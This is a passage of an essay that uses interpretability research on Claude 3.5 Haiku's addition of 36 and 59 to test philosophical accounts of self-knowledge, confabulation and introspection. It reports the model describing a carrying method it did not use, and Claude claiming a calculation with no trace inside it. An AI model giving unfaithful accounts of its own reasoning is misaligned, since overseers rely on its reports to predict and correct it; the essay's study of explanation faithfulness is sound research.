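# When a language model misdescribes its own arithmetic: what this shows about constitutive accounts of self-knowledge

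## The question: a right answer with a wrong explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked it for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. But they had also traced part of the computation inside the model and found that it used a different method, in which one path estimated the size of the sum while another determined its last digit.

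In philosophy, self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one feels, believes or wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have thought that it differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world, though they have never agreed on how. Constitutive accounts hold that in a rational thinker, having a belief is partly a matter of knowing that one has it. The exchange about 36 and 59 seems to be a problem for these accounts, because the model adds correctly and talks fluently about itself, yet describes itself wrongly. But its mistake was about how it had reached its answer, and a theory about knowing what one believes may not cover that. The question is whether a false account of how one reached an answer counts against a theory on which rational thinkers know their own minds.

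### What produced the answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it on large amounts of text rather than writing rules for addition into it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), a plain-language account of the same research, explains that during training the model acquires methods its developers cannot at first understand. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It produces them one at a time. For each new token, the whole network runs once, from the input to that token, with nothing written down in between. Researchers call one such run a forward pass. The nearest human equivalent is doing a sum in your head.

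Because the answer had to be one word, the model could not write out any working, and it produced 95 in a single forward pass. It generated the explanation after the addition was finished, using a separate pass for each token, and each pass took in the conversation so far.

This case has an advantage over most human cases as evidence about self-knowledge, because Lindsey and colleagues could trace part of the computation that produced the answer. When psychologists find that people have wrongly explained a choice, they usually infer the real cause from a pattern across many participants.

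The example also has a disadvantage, because many people doubt that a language model has beliefs, or anything else for self-knowledge to be knowledge of. But we can still ask whether a constitutive account would be in difficulty if a rational thinker added like this and explained itself like this. The exchange also doesn't show that models get everything about themselves wrong. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) dismiss a model's story about the process behind its "creative" writing. But they accept that a model shows a minimal form of introspection when it correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. Later experiments, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), planted representations inside models and looked at how the models' self-reports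 changed. The results suggest that models have a limited, functional kind of introspective awareness, though their apparent introspection is still often an illusion.

### Attitudes, reasons and processes

Suppose Nadia walks past the corner shop and comes to believe that it is shut. Her reason is that the lights are off. Her eyes and brain did a lot of processing to tell a dark window from a bright one, but she knows nothing about that processing.

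Nadia's belief is an attitude, a mental state directed at a content, in this case that the shop is shut. She could take other attitudes to the same content, such as hoping or fearing that the shop is shut. Intentions are attitudes too. In *Confabulation and Introspection*, Andreotta (2020) gives the examples of intending to watch *Back to the Future* and believing that Australia will win the Ashes. Andreotta observes that most of us think we know such attitudes of our own in a private and secure way, whereas we have to ask or watch a friend to learn theirs.

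Nadia's motivating reason is that the lights are off. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone bases a belief or an action, as when someone takes an umbrella because the sky looks dark. It need not be a good reason, or even true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who is moved to kill Desdemona by her supposed infidelity, although she is faithful. We can explain the killing by citing his belief that she is unfaithful, but that belief is a fact about Othello's mind, and as he deliberates he is thinking about Desdemona. Nadia's reason likewise concerns the lights rather than Nadia herself.

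Plenty of things cause beliefs without being anybody's reason for them. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a guide to the literature on reasons for belief, has the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes some groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has the beliefs, but she has no reason of her own for them. (The guide prefers the term "operative reasons", because it is controversial whether anything "motivates" a belief. The older word will do here for belief and action alike.)

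A "process" or "mechanism" is the causal workings by which someone or something reaches an attitude or an answer. The work of Nadia's visual system is one example. People rely on another when they recognise a friend's voice on the telephone from a single "hello", and they cannot say how it works.

So a person can know the content of a mental state without knowing the process behind it. If you ask Nadia what she thinks about the shop, she can tell you at once. If you ask how she came to think it, she will probably give her reason, that the lights are off. A neuroscientist asking the same question might want to know what happened in her retina, and she couldn't say. "How did you get that?" is ambiguous in the same way when you ask someone who has just done a sum, and this causes much of the difficulty with the model's reply. "I carried the 1" could be an attempt to describe a mechanism, or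 it could be the kind of thing people say when they give the steps that persuaded them.

### Confabulation

Philosophers and psychologists use "confabulation" for a sincere but ill-grounded explanation given by someone who is unaware that it is ill-grounded. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, who has lost much of his memory through damage to the frontal part of his brain and says he has been married for four months, when he has been married for thirty years. When someone asks how he can then have four children, he answers, falsely, that they are adopted. He is filling a gap with something plausible, and he believes it. Bortolotti is mainly interested in everyday confabulation, in which healthy people explain their choices and opinions while unaware of what produced them. She prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounding rather than its falsehood, since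 a person with no access to the evidence can still be right by accident.

Not every faulty answer to a "why" question is a confabulation, and Bortolotti distinguishes several cases that can be illustrated with the shop. A man might say he thinks the shop is shut because the lights are off, when they are in fact on behind a blind. He is wrong about the lights, but he has not confabulated, because he did believe they were off and drew his conclusion from that. A woman might give the same answer although she never noticed the lights and got the idea from the shabby sign over the door. She has confabulated, even if the lights are off. A third person might take "why do you think so?" as a request for a justification, and mention the lights because they are good evidence, without meaning to report what led him to his belief.

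The last possibility matters for the arithmetic. The carrying method is a sound justification of 95, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm the result. It fails only as a report of what happened in the forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues read it as a report, which is natural because the model was asked how it got its answer and replied in the first person and the past tense.

The sincerity part of the definition is hard to apply to a language model. Here, "confabulation" will describe only the model's output, an explanation that looks right but doesn't fit the facts, and will leave open whether anything in the model counts as sincere. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any plausible but untrue answer, including invented facts about strangers. The narrower sense, in which the speaker is explaining itself, is the one that bears on self-knowledge.

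### Two pictures of self-knowledge

On a detection account, self-knowledge comes from a mechanism that tracks inner states which exist independently of it. If Nadia believes that the shop is shut, the mechanism registers this and produces a second-order belief, the belief that she believes the shop is shut. The two beliefs are connected only by cause and effect, like the petrol in a tank and the reading on its gauge, so the mechanism can fail, just as a gauge can stick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong, who defended a view of this sort, allowed that one person's inner scanner could in principle be linked to somebody else's mind. On a constitutive account, if a thinker is rational and has the concept of belief, believing that the shop is shut is already, in part, believing that one believes it, so the two beliefs are not separate things that a cause could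 connect. Some defenders reverse the dependence and hold that taking oneself to have a belief can make it true that one has it. In both versions the link holds only under stated conditions, and hardly any philosopher now claims that people are infallible about all their mental states.

A detection theorist can easily explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribes how it adds. On this view, self-knowledge relies on a mechanism that detects inner states, and that mechanism may detect some states but not others. Apparently, nothing in the model connects the process that does the addition to the one that produces the explanation. A constitutive theorist doesn't think self-knowledge relies on a detection mechanism, so they need a different explanation for the error.

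### Two verdicts on the misreport

Constitutive theorists can reply that the misreport is irrelevant because their accounts cover knowledge of one's attitudes, not of the processes behind them. This reply is the attitude restriction. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the model believes that 36 and 59 make 95. Nothing in the exchange suggests that it was mistaken about having that belief, since it gave 95 as its answer and its explanation also ended at 95. Its mistake was about how it reached the answer, which a constitutive account need not cover.

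Nadia's case makes the restriction look harmless. She can know what she thinks without knowing how her visual system works, or even while holding a false theory of it. If she believed, as some ancient writers did, that the eyes see by sending out rays, she would be wrong about how she came to think the shop was shut, but she would still be right that she thinks so. Bortolotti similarly argues that human confabulators in general know what their attitudes and choices are but lack information about how those attitudes and choices came about.

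A critic may find this reply too convenient. "Knowledge of one's own mind" seems to cover a lot, but after the exchange about 36 and 59, defenders seem to apply it only to the part that the exchange left unchallenged. If they can classify every failure of self-description as a failure about "process", no failure could count against them. The critic can add that the model described adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1, which is much less remote than the workings of the retina. A person who said this would be reporting what she had done and thought on the way to her answer, and a mistake about that seems more intimate than Nadia's mistake about rays.

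Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people confabulate because they want to have met a rational obligation to explain their attitudes knowledgeably by their motivating reasons. If rational thinkers have this obligation, rationality seems to require more than knowing which attitudes one has, which is a worry for the many constitutive accounts that rest on rationality. Some philosophers go further, including Peter Carruthers, who takes human confabulation to show that we have no introspective access even to our beliefs and intentions, and learn about them by interpreting ourselves much as we interpret other people. Andreotta sets out Carruthers's position in order to reject it.

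Defenders and critics can agree on every fact about the exchange. They disagree about how much belongs to "one's own mind" in the relevant sense, and about whether anyone had a good reason to draw the line at attitudes before cases like this one made it useful. Nadia's belief that the shop was shut falls easily on one side of that line and her retina on the other. Her belief that the lights were off is harder to place, because it is both something she thinks and part of how she came to think the shop was shut. The same is true of the 15 that a schoolchild gets from adding 6 and 9, just before writing down the 5.

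## How a language model adds 36 and 59

How badly Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its addition depends on how it computed 95. If at some point it added 6 and 9 to get 15 and carried the 1, its explanation was roughly right, and philosophers have less to explain. If nothing inside it corresponded to the carry, its explanation described a step that never happened.

### Circuit tracing

In a language model, attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and the layers between them process the information at each position using many artificial neurons. Researchers can measure every neuron's activity, but they learn little from it because most neurons take part in several unrelated computations. One likely reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

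*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers got round this problem. They trained new units, called features, to reproduce the combined output of the neurons. The model with features in place of neurons is called the "replacement model". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it has 30 million features. The training penalised the use of many at once, so on average only 235 are active at each token. Having so few active at once makes features easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers look at the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

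For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the model's output. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so they remove the parts that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. They also group similar features by hand.

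The graph describes the replacement model, so it only suggests hypotheses about the original. To test them, the researchers suppress or swap features in the original model during a forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to activate a "say Austin" feature. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step, because replacing Texas with California changed the answer to California's capital.

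### What an operand plot shows

Addition suits this method well because it is possible to test every sum within a range. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b running from 0 to 99, and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. An operand plot shows the results for one feature on a grid, with a along one side and b along the other. Each of the 10,000 cells shows the feature's activity on one sum.

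The pattern in the grid shows what the feature responds to. Sums with the same total lie on a diagonal, so a feature for totals near 92 produces a diagonal band. A feature for totals ending in 5 produces thin parallel diagonals, ten cells apart. A feature that responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 produces a regular pattern of dots. A feature that depends on only one of the two numbers produces horizontal or vertical stripes.

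Within this range the plot describes the feature's behaviour completely, whereas a label based on samples of ordinary text is partly guesswork. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made many mistakes labelling the addition features from text alone. They had labelled the feature for a 6 and a 9 as one for sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the samples. That mistake would have been serious here because it confuses the inputs to the addition with its output.

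### Two paths to 95

The model first represents 36 and 59 in several ways at once, including by rough size and by last digit. The computation then splits into parallel paths.

On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which then activates a feature for sums near 92. The sum of 36 and 60 is 96, not 92, but the researchers' labels give only the approximate region in which each feature is active.

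The other path determines the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 together activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for the pair a "lookup table" feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Many people also know that 6 and 9 make 15 without working it out.

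The model could not go straight from the two digits to "ends in 5", for a mathematical reason that Ameisen and colleagues explain. A feature adds up the contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Let u(x) be the contribution of a first digit x, let v(y) be the contribution of a second digit y, and set the threshold at zero. Now suppose that a feature is active whenever the digits add up to 5. Then it must be active for 1+4 and for 2+3, so

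u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0.

Adding these together and rearranging gives

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0.

At least one of the two brackets must therefore be positive, so the feature is also active for 1+3 or 2+4, which make 4 and 6. A feature for a single pair of digits doesn't have this problem, so the model needs an intermediate stage in which features respond to particular pairs. The features for 6 and 9, 7 and 8, and other pairs whose sum ends in 5 can then all activate the "ends in 5" feature.

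Neither path is enough by itself. Suppose that "near 92" means anything from 87 to 97 (a width chosen only for illustration). Of those eleven candidates, only 95 ends in 5. If the estimate were vaguer, say from 82 to 102, it would also include 85, and the last digit would not distinguish 85 from 95. In the model, each path raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and 95 scores highest because it fits both. The model doesn't go through a list of candidates as this illustration does. The fuller account by Ameisen and colleagues also includes a path of medium precision and a late feature for sums whose last two digits are 95.

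This method doesn't need a carry. In the method taught at school, the carry makes the first digit of the answer 9 rather than 8. In 31+54, the tens digits are also 3 and 5, but the ones add up to only 5, so there is nothing to carry and the answer is 85. A child who looked only at the tens digits could not tell the two sums apart. The rough path distinguishes them because it uses the approximate size of the whole numbers, so an estimate near 92 already includes what the ones contribute.

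Ameisen and colleagues tested this picture by suppressing parts of it in the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the features along the last-digit path became inactive, while the rough path, including the "near 92" feature, stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the final 9 in 59, the model answered 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the rough features weakened the estimate of the total but did not affect the last-digit path.

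These results support the claim that the paths are separate. They are weaker evidence that no carry passes between them, because 9+9 and 6+6 both produce a carry, just as 6+9 does. A better test would change the ones digits to a pair that produces no carry and check whether the tens digit drops from 9 to 8.

The trace described so far is for the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", but the model gave its explanation in a conversation. If it had used a different method there, comparing its explanation with this trace would be unfair. Lindsey and colleagues therefore traced the answer 95 in the conversation too, and found the same set of features, from the inputs through the lookup table to the sum. Other models also seem to use the same neurons when the format changes. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations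 as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons at work in all three formats. Copying these neurons' activity from a successful run in one format into a failed run in another corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

### Scoring the explanation

The model's explanation has four parts, and they don't all fare equally well.

The model's explanation began, "I added the ones (6+9=15)". This is partly right. The lookup feature responds to this pair of digits, and the model uses it to get the last digit. But it activates a feature for sums ending in 5, which is equally active whether the total is 15, 45 or 95. Neither account of the circuit includes a feature for 15 as an intermediate total. A child who gets 15 has a 5 to write down and a 1 to carry, but only the 5 has a clear counterpart in the model's circuit.

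The model also said that it "carried the 1", but the researchers found no counterpart to this step. Something must have made the first digit 9 instead of 8, but calling that "carrying" would make the term too broad. Every method that gets the right answer must somehow take account of the ones when it settles the tens, so anyone who added correctly could truthfully say that they had carried the 1, even if they had counted on their fingers.

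The model's explanation continues: "then added the tens (3+5+1=9)". The model did arrive at a 9, and Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that promotes numbers beginning with 9. But they describe no step that adds 3, 5 and 1. The closest candidate is the rough path, which also helps fix the first digit, but by estimating the size of the whole sum. The word "then" is wrong as well, because the rough path doesn't need the ones to be added first.

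The last part, "resulting in 95", is correct, but it only repeats the answer.

The model was partly right about how it added the ones, but wrong to say that it carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by simulating the explanations in its training text but learned to add in some other way.

### How far to trust the tracing

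The conclusion that the model doesn't carry the 1 depends on the absence of a carrying step from the graph, and the graph is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The examples they publish are successes, and they think even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One problem is that the method takes as given which tokens the model attends to and doesn't explain why it attends to them. This matters little when the computation of interest happens elsewhere, as it seems to in addition. But for a multiple-choice question, Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph left out the step in which the model identified the right answer.

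The replacement model is also an imperfect copy. The researchers tested replacements for a smaller research model with 18 layers, using text in which the next token was not too easy to predict. The best replacement chose the same next token as the original only half of the time. When the researchers study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. Matching outputs also don't guarantee that the two models work in the same way. When the researchers made the same change to both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over the layers after that.

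The experiments on the original model ease some of these worries by showing that the features on the two paths affect its answer roughly as the graph predicts. But they can't show that the graph is complete. A carry could be hidden in the correction terms, in the attention layers or among the features the researchers removed to make the graph readable. The evidence for the two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence against a carry.

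The result may not hold for other models. The research on Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in March 2025, and a later model may add differently, explain itself better, or both. Other researchers have since studied how several other models do arithmetic, but not whether those models can correctly describe a sum they have just done. Their work can still help to show whether the missing carry is an artifact of Anthropic's method.

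### Heuristics and helices

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already asked whether language models do arithmetic from memory or with a general procedure, like the column addition children learn. They examined two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that the models do neither. To find out which neurons mattered, they replaced a neuron's activity during one sum with its activity during another and measured the effect on the answer. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the sums right. They matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. For example, one neuron was active in subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180. Other rules concerned the remainder when a number is divided by a smaller one, which is the kind of information a last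 digit gives.

They call this a "bag of heuristics" because many rough rules, in no particular order, each add a little support to the answers that fit them. Ameisen and colleagues found the same kinds of rule in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but there the rules also build on one another, so they prefer the term "graph of heuristics". Neither description includes the schoolbook procedure.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from a different question, which was how a model represents a number in the first place. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number a by a combination of a itself and the pairs

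cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair gives a position on a circle, like a hand on a dial with T marks. The number a gives a position along a line. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the whole arrangement is called a generalised helix.

On their account, the models use a "Clock" algorithm, which adds by turning the dials. On the dial with ten marks, 36 puts the hand at six tenths of a turn and 59 puts it at nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which leaves the hand at the 5. On the dial with a hundred marks, 0.36 of a turn and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, so the hand points to 95. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on that dial that a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The smaller dials presumably help to get the last digit right.

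To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they inserted the values their formula predicts for a number while the model was working on a different sum. This moved the model towards the corresponding answer almost as strongly as inserting the model's real activity for that number did. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, but they suspect it relies on an identity such as cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). They also allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a model uses together.

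The helix and the two paths are probably different views of similar processes. The dial with ten marks does the job of the last-digit path, while the line and the largest dial give information about size. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar comparison, though some of their features, such as the one for numbers beginning with 9, don't fit the helix. The dials don't need to record a carry either, because when the ones add up to more than nine, the hand on the ten-mark dial just goes round again.

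### The search for a carry

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports a result closer to the model's own explanation. In Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, the researchers found largely separate groups of neurons for the ones, the tens and the hundreds. While a model computed a sum such as 347+231=578, they could give the neurons for the ones the activity they had during 261+512=773. If the groups are separate, the answer should become 573. In the smaller Llama model, such swaps changed the answer in exactly the intended way for 51% of sums when they targeted the ones and for 33% when they targeted the tens.

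If Claude 3.5 Haiku had a group like this for the tens, "added the tens" would be partly right. The difference between the two descriptions may also be smaller than it looks. A feature for totals from 90 to 99 is also a feature for two-digit totals whose first digit is 9, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some of the rough rules about size are parts of a digit-by-digit system. A feature for totals near 92 fits this reading less easily, since it could also respond to totals below 90.

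Their main experiments used only sums without carries, but they also ran the kind of test that was missing for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which changing the ones should alter the tens if the model carries. They again started with 347+231, but set the neurons for the ones to their activity from 347+415, where 7 and 5 make 12. With a carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the model shifted mostly towards 572, which has the new ones digit and the old tens digit. So the neurons for the ones don't pass a carry to the neurons for the tens. Since the model can add correctly when there are carries, Baeumel and colleagues infer that a separate mechanism handles carries.

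Several researchers have looked for that mechanism with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover a piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether there is a carry into the hundreds. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes to follow addition through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found information about carries. But a successful probe shows only that the information is there. According to the paper, the model may not use it, and may not follow any procedure of passing carries from one digit to the next.

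Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether a model uses a carry when it adds. Dalton could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, and tried three methods of switching a carry from 0 to 1 or back, using sums where this should change only one digit of the answer. None of the methods worked reliably. The best produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases, and another never did so in 64 attempts. Dalton points out that the methods may have targeted the wrong place in the model, or that the model may spread the carry across many parts. But earlier studies had not found a carry that researchers could change with the right effects either.

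Dalton found a different result for carries that the fully trained model wrote out in its working. Blocking the model's access to the pair of steps in which it computed a carry and then used it disrupted the digit in question more than blocking a random pair of steps did, although it disrupted other digits too. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no written carry to rely on when it answered 95.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to an unwritten carry, in Qwen3-4B as it adds three ten-digit numbers. This model writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to account for the carry into a column before it has written any of the digits to the right of that column. Wen, Zhu and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the "carry potential", and rounds it down to a whole number to get the carry. The carry potential for a column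 is the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123+392+136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

This would explain why the model's errors are so often off by one. If the true value is 0.98 and the estimate is slightly too high, the estimate crosses the threshold and the model wrongly carries a 1. The errors cluster near such thresholds. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (*Close enough?*, 2026) looked for this pattern in multiplication by small models and didn't find it, so it may be specific to addition.

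For 36+59, the carry potential of the tens column would be 1.5, which rounds down to 1. If Claude 3.5 Haiku contained such a quantity, its report that it "carried the 1" would have some basis. But Qwen3-4B was doing a much longer sum and had to output each digit in turn, while Claude 3.5 Haiku could output 95 all at once. Even in Qwen3-4B, the proposed carry is an estimate based on all the columns to the right taken together. A child who carries the 1 adds the ones first and then takes the 1 from the result over to the tens, and no one has yet shown a language model doing that within a single forward pass.

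## How the model's explanation is produced, and whether training can tie it to the computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, but the researchers who traced its addition found no carry. So its explanation probably didn't come from inspecting the addition. The most likely source is the human writing in its training data.

### Two skills, learned separately

For most of its training, a language model predicts the next token of a text. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Some of this text, such as invoices and tables, contains sums without explanations. To predict the total on an invoice, the model has to get the addition right, and any internal method that does so will do. Other text, such as textbooks and homework forums, explains how to add. To predict these explanations, the model has to write about carrying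 the 1, because that is what people write.

Anthropic suggests that this is why the model's explanation doesn't match how it adds. Training compares the model's totals and explanations with those in the text, but never compares the explanations with how the model adds.

Training on text may even work against a true explanation. If the model had begun to write that it estimated the total at about 92 and looked up the last digit, training would have made those words less probable, because hardly anyone explains 36+59 like that. Developers later train models on people's judgements of whole answers, but those people can't see the circuit either. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, how convincing or human-like it seems, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the answer. They note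 that most studies measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing them with human ones, and "I carried the 1" would score very well either way.

Anthropic says only that the mismatch "may reflect" the two ways of learning. The researchers traced the forward pass that produced 95, not the later passes that produced the explanation. The evidence that the explanation is an imitation is therefore indirect, because it rests on the explanation's resemblance to what people write and its mismatch with the circuit. Tracing the word "carried" would give more direct evidence, because it could show whether the features that did the addition helped produce that word.

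Such a link is possible in principle, because as the model writes its explanation, its attention layers can draw on activations from earlier tokens, including those where the addition took place. Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs is therefore too strong if it means that this information is unavailable to the model. Anthropic's account depends only on the weaker claim that nothing in training made the model use the information when explaining itself.

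The model also does some new arithmetic while it explains. To write "6+9=15" it has to produce the 15, and to write "3+5+1=9" it has to produce the 9. So in a sense it did go through the schoolbook method, but only after it had answered. (It may not even have worked out the 9, since it could have copied it from the 95 already in the conversation.)

### Three readings of "how did you get that?"

The question can be about what happened in the model to produce the answer 95. On this reading, the reply is false where it mentions the carry and the separate addition of the tens.

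The question can also be a request for a method. Suppose a pupil asks a teacher how she got 100 for 25 times 4, a product she has known by heart for years. She might reply, "I doubled 25 and then doubled it again." This is false as an account of what she did, but it gives the pupil a way to get 100, which is probably what the pupil wanted. The model's reply is acceptable in the same way, since anyone who follows its steps will get 95.

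On a third reading, the person wants a justification, which is a reason to accept that 95 is correct. The reply is acceptable here too. Methods and justifications usually go together in arithmetic, but you can have one without the other. The fact that 95 − 59 = 36 justifies the answer, but you can't use that subtraction to find the answer because you need the 95 to start. If you instead use the method of reading 95 off a printed table, that won't persuade someone who suspects a misprint.

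The model's use of "I" and the past tense suggests that it is describing how it produced its answer, but the teacher used them too. Asking the model whether it really carried a 1 or only meant that one could do so wouldn't settle much, because the same kind of training would shape its reply.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend something like the third reading for practical use. They want people to treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate rather than as faithful accounts of its reasoning. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong for the sum, because the argument for 95 is sound however the model computed it.

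How the model reached its answer matters to anyone who wants to predict its mistakes. A child who forgets to carry will say that 36 and 59 make 85, but Claude 3.5 Haiku said 98 when researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36. Anyone who took the model's explanation as an account of how it reached its answer would expect the wrong errors. The explanation is a failure of self-knowledge only on this causal reading, because a method for adding 36 and 59, or a proof that they make 95, is not about the model.

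### When the working is on the page

The reply could have been true if the model had written out its working before answering. Dalton used a strict layout for such working, with a line for each completed column giving the two digits, the carry coming in, their total, the digit to write down and the carry going out. For 36+59, the first line would record that 6, 9 and a carry of 0 make 15, so the digit to write is 5 and the carry is 1. The second would record that 3, 5 and a carry of 1 make 9. The carry is then a token in the text, and every later forward pass takes it as input. An experimenter can change it without changing the rest of the sum. If a model added this way and used the carry it had written, its reply "I carried the 1" could be true on all three readings.

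This would not be impressive self-knowledge, since the model, like anyone else, could get it from the page. Each line also contains a small sum that the model still has to do in a single pass, so if someone asked how it got 15 from 6 and 9, it would be in the same position as before.

A model's written steps can also be false. When Anthropic gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched its computation, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it.

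*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) measured how often explanations match what happens inside a model, using two-step questions such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The models answered first and explained afterwards, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the sum. A second model picked out the intermediate step in each explanation, which here would be Ingmar Bergman, and the researchers tried to decode that step from the activations behind the answer. When the answer was correct, they succeeded for 48% of explanations from Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, and 69% from Gemma-2-27B, the largest.

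These figures are rough, because a model may represent Bergman without using that representation, and the decoding may miss a representation that is there. But they suggest that explanations given after the answer are often right about an intermediate step. The model could be right about the step without examining its own computation. If it has learned that Bergman directed *Persona*, it can use that fact once to answer the question and again to write the explanation. The explanation will then name the right step even if it doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

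### A causal standard for introspection

Comșa and Shanahan propose a standard that deals with such matches. They define a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

Comșa and Shanahan tried this out on two of Google's Gemini models. One wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, claiming among other things to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. They allow that other parts might correspond loosely to something real. For instance, "thinking about" elephants might correspond to activations that represent elephants' features. But they find it far more plausible that the model was mimicking how people describe writing.

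They then asked another model whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it correctly judged that the temperature was relatively low because its recent responses had been consistent and focused. The low temperature had helped make them so, and the model used them as evidence, so its report had the required causal link to the setting. At a high setting, the model did not answer the same question accurately.

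The claim that the model carried the 1 fails this standard because it is inaccurate. But suppose a second model learned the same explanations from the same text and also, by chance, learned to add in columns internally. If Anthropic's account is right, this model would give the same explanation, and the explanation would be true. It still wouldn't be introspecting, because it would have given that explanation however it added. Bortolotti's reason for defining confabulation by its lack of grounding rather than its falsehood applies here too. The basic defect in Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation is that it probably doesn't depend on the addition, and the error about the carry results from this.

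An experimenter could test whether the explanation depends on the computation by changing how the model adds while keeping its answer at 95, then checking whether the explanation changes too.

The standard is lenient in one respect, since it allows the causal link to run through text that anyone can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures, and takes this as a sign of general reasoning about such systems. Many researchers therefore look for privileged access, which is a stricter standard. A model has privileged access if it can draw on information about its own internal state that outside observers don't have. The usual test is to train two models on the same data about one of them. If that model has privileged access, it should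 learn to describe itself better than the other model learns to describe it.

### Training a model to describe its own workings

If ordinary training never compares explanations with computations, developers could try adding training that does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this by measuring what went on inside a "target" model and then training an "explainer" model to state the results in answer to three kinds of question. The explainer was sometimes a copy of the target and sometimes a different model.

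In the first task, the explainer had to say what sort of text activates a given feature. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The correct descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database of feature labels. The researchers tested the explainers on features kept out of the training data.

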